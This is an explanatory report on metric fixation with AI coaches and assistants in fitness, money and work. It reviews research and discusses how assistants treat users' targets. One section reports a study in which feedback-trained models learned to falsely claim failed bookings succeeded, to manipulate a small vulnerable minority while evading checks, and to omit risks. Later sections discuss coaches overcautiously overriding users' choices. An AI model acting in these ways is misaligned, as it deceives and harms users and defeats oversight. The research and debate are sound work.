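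The direction of a coach's influence therefore depends on what it is rewarded for. A coach rewarded for user satisfaction might lower users' standards, because a person who is content with 4,000 steps is easy to please. Rewarding steps creates a clearer incentive to increase fixation, since people who care more about steps will probably take more of them. Rewarding retention could have either effect.

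### Training on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate users when its reward favored manipulation. The researchers repeatedly trained models, including the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

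In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior such as drug use. The researchers varied the share of users who would reward the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

The setting most like coaching involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, so they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. Similarly, an AI coach trained on ratings might stop mentioning injuries to a runner who is always happiest after a long run.

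However, the researchers chose settings in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded, and they acknowledge that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic. They also made vulnerable users easy to recognize by describing them in ways that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such descriptions, although months of conversation might reveal much the same thing. The experiments show a model learning to exploit what people already want or to influence a single decision, but not to gradually change what somebody values, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

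The researchers' safeguards were only partly effective. Adding safety training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Filtering out problematic conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

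Sycophancy is a simpler way for a coach to make fixation worse. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models tended to confirm users' beliefs, and some evidence that training on human ratings contributes to this. A sycophantic coach might tell Richard, who kept running on an injured ankle, that his streak was worth it. But it would also agree with a user who said she was sick of counting steps. Sycophancy would therefore tend to strengthen each user's existing attitude, which is little support for the idea that coaches would push everyone the same way.

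### A small effect on many people

Suppose 50 million people use AI coaches, and the coaches raise the share of users who are fixated on a metric by 2 percentage points:

50,000,000 × 0.02 = 1,000,000 people

Both inputs are invented. The same increase among Oura's 5 million members would mean 100,000 people, if all of them used its coach.

The 2 points are a net increase. If coaches made 3% of users fixated and freed another 3% from fixation, the total wouldn't change. The effects of thousands of human trainers, some too pushy and some too lenient, might roughly cancel out in this way. A single AI coach could have the same bias with all its users, and one update could change that bias for everyone.

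Some evidence suggests that AI persuasion affects most kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues split participants in the comparison with human experts by demographic, political and psychological traits, and AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of 49 groups. The earlier finding that personal information adds little also suggests that the same arguments work on many people. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India usually differed from those in the United Kingdom and the United States. But they pooled their experimental conditions for this comparison, so the gap may reflect how people in each country respond in general, rather than how AI affects them.

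Personalized advice could make users' behavior more varied than a universal target does. Even without AI, a preset goal of 10,000 steps pushes millions of people in the same direction. If a coach instead gave one user a goal of 5,000 steps and another 9,000, and advised a third to swim rather than count steps, fewer people would be chasing a number that didn't suit them. But if every personal target rises from week to week, the coach could still bias all its users toward increasing their numbers.

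### Quitting, and talking people out of it

Users can leave a coach they dislike. Google lets users hide its coach, and about 15% of Oura's paid members don't stay for 12 months. Users can also keep wearing a device while ignoring its software. One participant in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) wore a Fitbit on about 88% of days but viewed a page on fewer than 3% of the occasions recorded.

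Quitting mainly protects people who find the coach annoying. Someone fixated on her readiness score may be delighted with a coach that discusses it every morning. If annoyed users leave and fixated users stay, average satisfaction will rise even though the coach hasn't improved. A company that relied on current users' ratings could then mistake fixation for success.

The need to retain users could also give a company a reason to prevent fixation. A user who exhausts herself chasing a target may cancel her subscription, so a coach trained to keep subscribers for years might be more likely to suggest rest than one trained to raise this week's step count. This incentive exists only if fixation eventually drives users away, which it had not done in Richard's case.

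A coach could also use its persuasive ability to reduce fixation, as Bloom's coach seems to have done for a few users. It could ask a user what the steps are for and remind her that she once said she wanted to travel at seventy. AI can change the minds of people who start out opposed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts, 48% of the people who initially disagreed with a political position supported it after talking to an AI.

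Acting on a new opinion may be harder than forming one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but changed behavior mostly among those who did. If coaching works similarly, it would be easier to get a keen walker to do another 2,000 steps than to get a fixated one to stop at 8,000, and the fixated walker might agree to stop but keep walking anyway. This is speculative, because signing a petition is a single act, while cutting back on steps means breaking a habit.

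The Bloom trial, Lee and colleagues' trial and Ozolcer and Bae's pilot did not measure metric fixation, so they can't show whether an AI coach causes it. To find out, researchers could give all participants the same tracker and randomly assign half of them an AI coach as well. Before the trial and six months into it, participants would choose between options such as a walk that completes their step goal and lunch with a friend. The researchers could also ask participants to go a week without seeing their numbers and record who refuses.

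Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of people without a coach are fixated on their metrics, compared with 12% of people with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, far more than the Bloom trial had.

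## Metrics for money and productivity

People also track their money and work, and AI assistants can help with both. Researchers have run careful experiments on how often investors look at their returns, but few on people who track their own spending or working hours. Much of what economists know about metrics at work comes from studying employees whose pay depends on a number, whose situation differs from that of a novelist counting words for her own benefit.

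| Metric | What it usually stands for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Savings rate (the share of income saved) | Security, or the freedom to stop working | What the saver went without |
| Monthly spending | Living within one's means | Whether the purchases were worth it |
| Portfolio value | A comfortable retirement | How long it will be until the money is needed |
| Words written | Progress on a book | Whether the words are any good |
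| Hours of focused work | Getting important things done | Whether the work was important |
| Daily income | Making a living | How easy it was to earn money that day |

Financial metrics avoid one of the main problems with wearables, because a bank balance is exact and a sleep score isn't.

### Budgets and savings rates

Budgeting apps can help. The economists Bruce Carlin, Arna Olafsson and Michaela Pagel studied the arrival of a personal finance app in Iceland and found that people who adopted it paid less in bank fees and penalties, which is a gain for almost everyone. Staff at the Ontario Securities Commission, which regulates investment firms in the Canadian province, reviewed the features that firms use to engage their clients and counted tools for tracking savings goals among the good examples, according to a notice carried by Mondo Visione. They had concerns about other features.

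A savings rate is more like a step count, because a higher number is better only up to a point. Suppose a woman wants to stop working once her savings reach 25 times her annual spending, a popular rule of thumb for early retirement. If she saves a share *s* of a steady income and earns 3% a year after inflation, the number of years *n* this takes is:

n = ln(1 + 0.75 × (1 − s) ÷ s) ÷ ln(1.03)

| Savings rate | Left to spend from every $100 | Years until she can stop working |
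|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80 | 47 |
| 30% | $70 | 34 |
| 40% | $60 | 26 |
| 50% | $50 | 19 |
| 60% | $40 | 14 |
| 70% | $30 | 9 |

Raising her savings rate from 20% to 30% brings her retirement forward by about 13 years and cuts her spending by an eighth, while raising it from 60% to 70% brings retirement forward by about four years and cuts her spending by a quarter. The last rows also make the metric look better than it is, because part of the time saved comes from lowering the savings target. At a savings rate of 70%, she retires early only if she is content to live on $30 of every $100 for the rest of her life, and an app that congratulates her on each increase does not measure whether she is.

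Some people save more than they want to. In a 2008 paper on "tightwads" and "spendthrifts", Scott Rick, Cynthia Cryder and George Loewenstein described tightwads as people who find paying so unpleasant that they spend less than they would ideally like. This is close to over-optimization, because tightwads act differently from how they would choose to on reflection. But they dislike paying whether or not they track anything, so the research doesn't show that a savings metric makes anyone a tightwad. It does suggest that tightwads might be at risk when they use one, since a savings target gives them a respectable reason to refuse a dinner they would have enjoyed.

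### What happens when investors keep checking

Checking an accurate number too often can cause a different problem. *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler, Tversky and colleagues, 1997) defines myopic loss aversion as the combination of being more sensitive to losses than to gains and evaluating outcomes frequently.

A coin toss shows how the two combine. Heads wins $200 and tails loses $100. If a loss feels 2.5 times as bad as a gain of the same size feels good, one toss has a negative value:

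0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25

Two tosses judged by their combined result have a positive one, because a win usually covers a loss:

0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = 25

Someone with these feelings would accept both tosses if she saw only the total, but would turn down each toss if she had to watch them one at a time, even though the money at stake is the same.

Thaler and colleagues had students divide a portfolio between two funds over 200 periods, learning from experience how the funds behaved. The bond-like fund never lost money, while the stock-like fund returned an average of 1% per period, with a standard deviation of 3.54%. Some students saw their results after every period, while others saw combined results for eight or 40 periods. If returns simply add up, the stock fund loses money about 39% of the time over one period, 21% over eight and 4% over 40.

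In an experiment by Thaler and colleagues, the students who received the most frequent updates on their returns took the least risk and earned the least money. When the researchers raised all returns enough to eliminate losses, students accepted more risk, which suggests that they had been avoiding losses rather than ups and downs in general.

An undergraduate thesis, *Myopic Loss Aversion in Investment Behavior*, repeated the experiment with 53 students and got similar results. For a final choice that would last 400 periods, students who had seen every return put an average of 63% of their money in bonds, compared with 31% for those who had seen ten-period averages. The thesis offers another explanation, that students who saw every return may have avoided stocks partly because they couldn't tell how well stocks were doing. They had to work out the long-run average in their heads, while the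 software calculated averages for the others.

Both experiments were designed so that caution was a mistake. According to the thesis, the chance of the stock fund doing worse than the bond fund over 400 periods was about 0.01%. Real stocks offer no such assurance, and a person who needs her money next year may be right to avoid them.

### Professional traders and ordinary savers

Experience doesn't seem to make people immune. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, invited professional currency traders, who didn't know they were in an experiment, to try a new trading platform for two weeks. Each trader started with £1 million in pretend money and could buy or sell a single fund at any time. They kept one five-hundredth of their profit as trading credit, which averaged about £1,010. The researchers randomly assigned some traders to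 see prices every second and others every four hours.

Over the last fifth of the experiment, traders with second-by-second prices held 27.4% of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 36.4% for traders with slower updates. The slower-update group also made 53% more profit on average. Years of experience made no clear difference to either result.

The difference in how much risk traders took is better evidence than the difference in their profits. Larson and colleagues designed the fund to rise by making each upward price movement slightly larger than the market's, and one unusually good week pushed its average return to 236%, so anyone who held more of it was likely to earn more. In both groups, the average profit was above the 90th percentile, which means a few very large wins account for much of the average. The analysis also covers only 151 of the 342 people who registered, because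 many never logged in or never traded.

The best test with ordinary savers found no effect from checking returns less often. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real mutual funds for a year. They paid half to look at their returns every week and half every six months. Both groups put about the same share into stocks, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out more than a small increase from checking less often.

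In a second experiment, Beshears and colleagues investigated why earlier studies had found an effect. Many of those studies used an extreme bet, which gained 250% a third of the time and lost everything the rest of the time. With that bet, people who saw results less often took more risk. The effect disappeared when the researchers reduced the outcomes to a 25% gain and a 10% loss, and also when they kept the extreme bet but spread the results over three weeks.

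Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) disagree in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*. They ran larger experiments with students at universities in the Netherlands and Austria and found the effect in every version, including one with the same modest gains and losses. They argue that realistic returns may make the effect smaller, so earlier studies had too few participants to detect it. That is a good answer to the null result for modest returns in the laboratory, but a less convincing one to the year-long study, which is closest to how people save and could have detected a fairly small difference.

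### Seeing a loss or being able to react to it

In most of these experiments, people who saw their results less often also had to commit their money for longer, so they had fewer chances to react. The difference between seeing less and being less able to react matters for the design of an AI assistant, which could send fewer updates or slow down trading.

Fellner and Sutter (2005), in *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion*, separated the two by giving students 100 units of money to keep or bet in each of 18 rounds. All the students in the first two rows below saw the result of every round.

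| Could change the bet | Saw results | Average bet |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | Every round | 33.3 |
| Every third round | Every round | 64.8 |
| Every third round | Every third round | 56.6 |

Students bet almost twice as much when they couldn't react to each result, and hiding the results made no significant further difference. Other researchers have found that only the frequency of feedback matters. Larson and colleagues' traders were always free to trade, so seeing more prices was enough to change their behavior. The freedom to react and the frequency of feedback probably both have an effect, and neither matters more in every setting.

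Fellner and Sutter also let 53 students choose how often to revise their bets, and 60% chose every round. The share wasn't significantly different in another group that was told people with less flexibility had earned more. But when the researchers assigned a starting arrangement and charged a small fee to switch, most students kept what they had. Of those who started with less flexibility, 26% switched, compared with 7% of those who started with more. An app's default setting may therefore matter more than an explanation of why checking less often is a good idea.

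If frequent checking does reduce risk-taking, it harms investors differently from how step counts harm walkers. A walker who paces her kitchen to raise her step count does too much. A nervous investor also wants her number to rise, but she reacts to short-term changes and gives up growth she may need in 30 years. An AI assistant's daily message about her portfolio could encourage this even if every detail were correct.

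### Points for trading

Investment apps also add their own metrics. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) reports an experiment in which 2,430 Canadians received $10,000 in pretend money and traded six made-up stocks over seven simulated weeks. The prices came from real companies, and participants earned up to $1.70 depending on how much money they had at the end.

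One group received 100 points for every purchase or sale. Every 1,200 points were worth one cent, so no one could earn more than about eight cents from points. People who received points still made 39% more trades than people who didn't, or about seven more, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and income. Seven trades earned about 0.6 cents in points.

This resembles the experiment in which students worked longer for points they could exchange for a flavor of ice cream they liked less. But participants new to trading could also have taken the points as a hint that frequent trading was sensible, as beginners might with a real app.

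The extra trades did no measurable harm in the experiment. All groups finished with about $12,400 to $12,500, and those who received points spread their money across stocks as well as the others did. But the simulation had no trading fees and lasted only one session. The Ontario Securities Commission worries about extra trading because earlier research on real accounts found that people who trade more tend to earn less.

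A third group saw a list of the most traded stocks. They traded no more often, but the listed stocks made up 50% of the value of their trades, compared with 44% for people without the list. Features can therefore change what people buy without changing how often they trade, and a company that checks only the number of trades would miss this effect.

The commission later tested whether similar features could help investors diversify, which means spreading money across investments so that one bad result does less damage. In an experiment described on GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, its website for investors, more than 4,000 Canadians traded eight stocks. They saw a diversification score out of 100, a diversification goal, a leaderboard or badges. Each feature increased diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%.

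These experiments suggest that people do more of what an app scores. Whether that helps them depends on what the company scores. Diversification is a better target than trading, since most people saving for retirement benefit from it, but it is still a proxy. Someone could get an excellent score by spreading her money evenly over eight bad stocks. The researchers supplied the metric in both experiments, so the results apply best to preset metrics. An investor who chose to count her own trades might trust the count less.

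### The writer who counts words

The standard theory of what happens at work when an employer can measure only some tasks well comes from a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. An employee has limited time and energy, so spending more on one task leaves less for the others. She will divide her effort between two tasks only if an extra hour on each is worth the same to her. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task alone, she shifts effort to it and the other task suffers, which is known as the multitask problem. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed salary with no bonus.

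A novelist who sets herself a daily word count can have a similar problem. Suppose she has four hours a day in which she must both draft and revise, and she drafts 500 words an hour. Suppose also that the value of a day's work is the hours she spends drafting multiplied by the hours she spends revising, so that each is useless without the other.

| Words written | Hours drafting | Hours revising | Value of the day's work |
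|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A target of 1,000 words a day would help a writer who keeps polishing her first page, because it would move her from the first row to the second. If she then raised it to 1,500, her word count would rise by half, but the book would start to get worse. The formula is invented, and it is too harsh on the last row because many writers draft for a week and revise the next. A high daily count does them no harm as long as they eventually revise.

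Holmström and Milgrom's theory is about pay, so applying it to the novelist is an extrapolation. She gets no bonus for words and can drop the target at any time. She can also read her own pages, while an employer often relies on a measure because it lacks that information. The theory applies to her only if reaching the count feels rewarding in itself. Etkin's experiments provide some evidence that it can, since counting pages made people read faster even though they weren't paid for them, but none of those people were trying to write a good book.

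An AI assistant might make the multitask problem better or worse. Unlike a word counter, a language model can read the draft and comment on the revision too. If it turned its comments into a quality score, the novelist would have a number for both tasks, and the experiments on quantification fixation suggest that this would reduce the distortion. But she might then start writing to raise the score. An assistant can also write words itself, and a word count that includes them is almost meaningless as a sign of progress.

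### Taxi drivers and daily income targets

Taxi drivers offer a rare chance to study something close to a self-chosen target at work. Many New York drivers rent a cab for a shift, keep their fares and go home when they like. In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. The researchers suggested that drivers aim for a certain income each day and stop once they reach it.

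Such a target would cost a driver money. For example, a driver who wants $200 a day might be able to earn $40 an hour on a busy day but only $20 on a quiet one.

| Plan | Busy day | Quiet day | Total for 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $200 | 5 hours | 10 hours | $400 |
| Work the same hours every day | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours | $450 |
| Work longer on the busy day | 10 hours | 5 hours | $500 |

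The driver who meets his target every day earns the least. His mistake is to apply the target to a single day, much as the nervous investor judges her pension by a single week. He doesn't cheat, he measures his earnings accurately, and he wants what the metric measures. A daily target may still be useful, because a driver who promised himself to make up the money later in the week might keep going home early.

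Henry Farber, another economist, doubted that drivers behave this way, partly for a statistical reason. Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by the hours worked. If a record overstates the hours, the day looks both longer and worse paid, which creates a false link between long days and low hourly earnings. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using other drivers' earnings on the same day to estimate how good the day was. In a 2005 paper, Farber instead looked at when drivers ended their shifts. He found that the decision depended mainly on how long they had been working and not on how much they had made.

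Farber returned to the question in 2015 with a much larger set of data, covering New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, even when the higher earnings were unexpected. Few drivers showed the pattern that a strict income target would produce. New drivers who responded less well to good days were more likely to quit, and those who stayed got better at responding to them.

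The larger datasets favor Farber's view that strict targets are uncommon among taxi drivers, but they don't show that income targets are harmless for drivers who have them. None of this research asked drivers what their targets were, so researchers had to guess from when drivers went home. Taxi drivers can also discover a bad target quickly, because those who go home early on a busy night can see what their colleagues made. A walker with a bad step goal or a novelist with a bad word count may wait years for such clear feedback.

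### Tracking time at a computer

Time-tracking software is the closest match to a fitness tracker, since people often install it for themselves. In 2016, Young-Ho Kim and colleagues tested TimeAware, which recorded how people used their computers and displayed a summary on the screen, with 24 people over eight weeks. Two versions of the program drew on the same kind of records, but one emphasized productive time and the other emphasized distracting time. Only people who used the version emphasizing distracting time became more productive.

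The result suggests that how software presents a metric can matter as much as the decision to track it. It also fits with loss aversion, if people experience a distracting hour as a loss. An AI assistant constantly makes this kind of choice, because it can describe the same day as "you focused for five hours" or "you lost three hours".

But TimeAware judged productivity by which programs people used. It would rate a wasted afternoon in a word processor above solving a problem while chatting with a colleague. The study therefore shows that feedback can change how people spend time at a computer, which is useful to someone who wants to stop browsing the news, but it can't show whether they did better work. With about a dozen people using each version, it is also too small to reveal whether a minority became anxious about every break.

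### When an employer counts AI use

Employers have begun to assess their employees' use of AI. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Employees can explain their AI use when answering a review question, but they would have much less chance to do so if they were ranked by how many requests they send to an AI model or how much text it processes for them.

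Such a ranking would be an imposed metric, so Holmström and Milgrom's theory would apply to it. The employer presumably wants better or faster work, and AI use is a poor proxy for that because it is an input. An engineer who solves a problem with one good request would rank below a colleague who needed 50. Adversarial Goodhart could also occur, as with the insurance customer who waves her arm to add steps. Staff who feared a low rank could ask an AI agent to summarize documents that nobody intends to read, which would raise both their score and the company's bill.

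A ranking might still help at first, because employees who have never tried a tool can't know whether it would help them, and a little pressure could get them to find out. After that, the employer learns very little from the number. A freelancer who tracked her own AI use could stop counting once she had learned what the tool was good for, but an employee in a ranking has to keep her usage up for as long as her manager checks the ranking.

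## How an assistant should treat a metric its user has chosen

An assistant that helps a user improve a metric will sometimes have reason to think the metric is no longer helping her. It can defer to the target she set, protect her well-being as it sees it, or help her check whether the target is achieving what she wanted.

### Deferring to the target

The main argument for deferring is that the user knows her own life and the assistant doesn't. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what she will do with its answer. A woman pacing her kitchen at 11:40 p.m. may be chasing her step goal, or she may be walking to calm herself after terrible news. She has no obligation to explain which. People are also entitled to goals that look pointless to others, as a collector's often do.

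Deferring to the user's metric also limits the power of the company behind the assistant. If a company trains its model to overrule targets the company considers unhealthy, it applies one view of a good life to millions of people, and any mistake affects all of them. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not letting its models use the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey.

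A user's stated target can be weak evidence of what they want, particularly if the coach suggested it. In that case, a coach that defers to the target is largely following its own judgment rather than the user's.

Following an instruction also takes some interpretation. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. The assistant did what the words allowed but misread her intention. A user who sets a target of 10,000 steps also has an intention, so an assistant that attends only to the number isn't fully deferring to that user.

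### Protecting the user's well-being

Some harms are serious and hard to undo, and pursuing a metric can distort the judgment a person needs to notice them. Richard kept running on an injured leg and ankle and thought his streak was worth it. A human trainer who saw a client limping wouldn't start the next set just because the client asked. Users may even ask for protection in advance. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

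The usual objection is that this is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for her own good and without her consent. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Most over-optimization is like the risky bridge, because the person knows what she is giving up, as when a woman skips lunch with her sister to finish a walk.

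The assistant is also a poor judge of well-being, because it tends to protect what it can measure. Suppose it tells a woman to cancel a Sunday walk because her readiness score is low, but the walk is her only hour with a friend that week. The assistant has replaced her proxy for well-being with its own, which is also subject to Goodhart's law.

Excessive caution can also make real warnings less effective, because a person who has ignored many needless warnings will probably ignore the next one. Some users of Google's coach already complain about its repeated advice to rest.

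### Helping the user check the target

An assistant can ask what the metric is for, supply a relevant fact or two and leave the decision to the user. The user then judges the target by her own standards rather than those of the company that makes the assistant. The question also prompts her to check whether the metric still serves its purpose, which people tend to forget to do once a target has become a habit.

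But questions aren't neutral. "Is this streak really worth your health?" implies that it isn't, and a persuasive AI could lead users to the answer it favors. Users may also rationalize, as Nicholls and Ogden's participants did when they explained why their exercise wasn't a problem.

Asking for reasons also favors reasons that are easy to put into words. "It's good for my blood pressure" is an easy answer, but few people could say on demand what they love about a canal in the evening. Nguyen thinks metrics attract people partly because a number needs no further justification. So a coach that keeps asking for justifications might make the number more attractive.

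Constant questioning can also become a pressure of its own. A woman whose coach asks every evening whether her steps still serve her has acquired a second thing to get right. To see how often asking is worthwhile, suppose that each question costs her 1 unit of annoyance and that catching a case of over-optimization is worth 50. If a question on an ordinary evening has a one in 200 chance of catching one, the expected gain is:

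50 ÷ 200 = 0.25

That is less than the burden of asking. If she has just mentioned a sore foot and the chance rises to one in ten, the expected gain from asking rises to 5. The numbers are invented, but they show why an assistant should ask when something has changed rather than on a daily schedule.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organized the new version around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The model should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping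 people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview |
| Long-term interests | Help people pursue what matters to them, and attend to the circumstances of those affected | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests |
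| Engagement | Optimize for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit her | Don't seek engagement or reliance for its own sake, and be engaging only as a trusted friend is |

The commitment on engagement comes from OpenAI's account of the version of its Model Spec in force in March. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions line by line and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

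Anthropic puts more explicit weight than OpenAI on the user's long-term welfare, which gives Claude a clearer reason to mention a sore ankle that the user would rather ignore. The two approaches differ less when the user insists. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally to err towards autonomy. In the 2025 version of its guidelines, OpenAI aimed to maximize users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible, and to have the assistant ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Under either document, a model would probably check the target first and then defer to the user.

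That leaves the difficult details open, such as how often to ask, or how much pain justifies refusing to plan a run. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Over-optimization is usually a hard case, since the same Sunday walk can be excessive for one woman and sensible for another. OpenAI's revision may help a coach remember why a user wanted to walk, because it adds guidance on context, memory and personalization, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

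Most people use these models through another company's product, and that company gives the model its own instructions. In OpenAI's 2025 chain of command, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, within limits that OpenAI sets. Anthropic lets businesses shape and restrict what Claude does, but not turn it against its users. A fitness company could tell either model to raise every target by 5% a week without obviously breaking these rules, but after a few months the instruction could harm many users.

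The documents also describe how models are meant to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach them things nobody intended.

### An injured runner guarding a streak

Suppose a man has run every day for 340 days. His shin has hurt for a week, and at nine in the evening he asks his coach for the shortest run that will count.

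If a runner has had shin pain for a week but wants to keep his daily streak, a coach that defers to him might reply, "One kilometer counts. Keep it slow and you'll be on day 341." This doesn't tell him that the pain could be a stress fracture, which is what he most needs to know to make an informed choice.

A protective coach might tell a runner with leg pain, "I won't plan a run tonight. I've replaced this week's workouts with rest." That is good advice if the bone is cracked. But the coach can't examine the runner's leg, and he doesn't need its permission to run. He may run anyway and not mention pain next time, which would leave the coach with less information than before.

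A coach that helps him check could answer, "One kilometer would count. But a week of shin pain can mean a stress fracture, and running on one can turn a few weeks off into months. Is the pain in one spot on the bone, or does it hurt when you're standing still? If so, please don't run until somebody has examined it."

This is the best of the three replies, and what the coach should do next depends on his answer. If the pain is in one spot, the coach should stop helping with runs until he has seen a professional, even if he objects. If his calf is just stiff and he still wants day 341, it should help him do the kilometer as safely as possible, because the risk is small and it is his to take. The coach can wait until morning to ask what the streak is for, because someone who is in pain and three hours from losing 340 days of effort is unlikely to think about it clearly.

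### A saver who puts off the dentist

Suppose a woman takes home $4,000 a month and aims to save 40% of it, or $1,600. She needs a filling that costs $250. She asks her assistant, which can edit her calendar, to cancel her dental appointment so she can reach 40% this month.

If it defers, it replies, "Canceled. You're on track for 40%." If it protects her, it replies, "I've kept the appointment and lowered this month's savings target to 34%." The checking reply needs some arithmetic. With the filling, her savings rate for the month would be:

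(1,600 − 250) ÷ 4,000 ≈ 34%

Over the year, the same filling would make far less difference:

(19,200 − 250) ÷ 48,000 ≈ 39.5%

If she waits and the tooth needs a root canal and crown costing, say, $2,000, her rate for the year would fall to about 36%. So the assistant could reply, "The filling would lower this month's rate to 34%, but the year's only to 39.5%. Waiting could cost a lot more. Is there a reason to put it off, or shall I keep the appointment?"

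This case is easier than the runner's because going to the dentist also improves her metric if she measures it over a year. Canceling doesn't save the $250, since a cavity that needs a filling will still need one later. Like the taxi driver with a daily income target, she has applied a sensible goal to too short a period.

The question still matters because she may know something the assistant doesn't. Perhaps her new dental insurance starts in three weeks, or she expects to lose her job on Friday and wants the cash. A protective assistant would misjudge both situations. It would also disobey her instruction about her own calendar and money, which is worse than giving her unwelcome advice.

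If she answers that she just hates seeing anything below 40%, the assistant could ask what the savings are meant to pay for and suggest a separate fund for health costs, so that going to the dentist no longer feels like a failure. If she still refuses to go, it should cancel the appointment, perhaps after telling her which symptoms would mean the tooth needs urgent care.

### A freelancer who logs hours

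Suppose an illustrator wants to log 35 hours a week, and her timer runs only while her drawing program is open. She has discovered that small edits are an easy way to add hours. The time she spends thinking about a difficult book cover isn't logged, because she does it while walking. On Friday she has 31 hours and asks her assistant to find four more.

A deferential assistant would reply with a list of small edits, while a protective one would say, "You've worked enough this week. Take the afternoon off." There is less reason to protect her than the runner, since four more hours at a desk put her in no danger and she may need the money. She can also judge far better than the assistant whether her illustrations are good enough.

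The assistant might help her check by saying, "I can find four hours of edits. But the book cover is due on Tuesday, and you told me last week you weren't happy with it. Would you rather spend the afternoon on that, even if the timer doesn't record all of it?" This works because it reminds her of her own opinion. If she chooses the edits, the assistant should list them without further comment. One Friday of dull edits does little harm, and the assistant can raise the subject again if she spends a month avoiding the cover.

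The answer changes if she bills by the hour, because the number then affects what her client pays. If she is stretching out edits to fill the log, she is overcharging the client. The assistant should decline to help her do this because it is dishonest, regardless of how it affects her well-being.

In each of these cases, the assistant does best when it answers the request, adds the most relevant fact and asks at most one or two questions. After the user replies, it should usually defer, and it should refuse only when there are signs of serious harm.

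### Asking, reviewing and setting limits

Companies can also build some of this into the product, so it doesn't depend on the model saying the right thing at the right moment. Researchers have tested few of these measures as ways to prevent over-optimization.

The simplest measure is to ask the user, when they set a goal, what the metric is for. In *Fostering Engagement with Personal Informatics Systems*, Gulotta, Forlizzi and colleagues describe a test of Fitbit Plan, a website that asked people to explain why they had chosen a step goal and gave them time to elaborate. Its users took more steps than people who used the standard Fitbit dashboard. This is good evidence that reflection can motivate people. But because the researchers judged success by steps, the test can't show whether reflection helped anybody stop at a sensible number. People who have worked out good reasons for a target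 might even pursue it harder.

Gulotta and colleagues also recommend reviewing the goal regularly. They point out that changing a goal can feel like failing, especially if the software treats the change as unusual. If the coach and the user agree at the start to reconsider the target after six weeks, lowering it becomes part of the plan. They add that the timing should suit the person, because prompts that don't seem meaningful are a burden.

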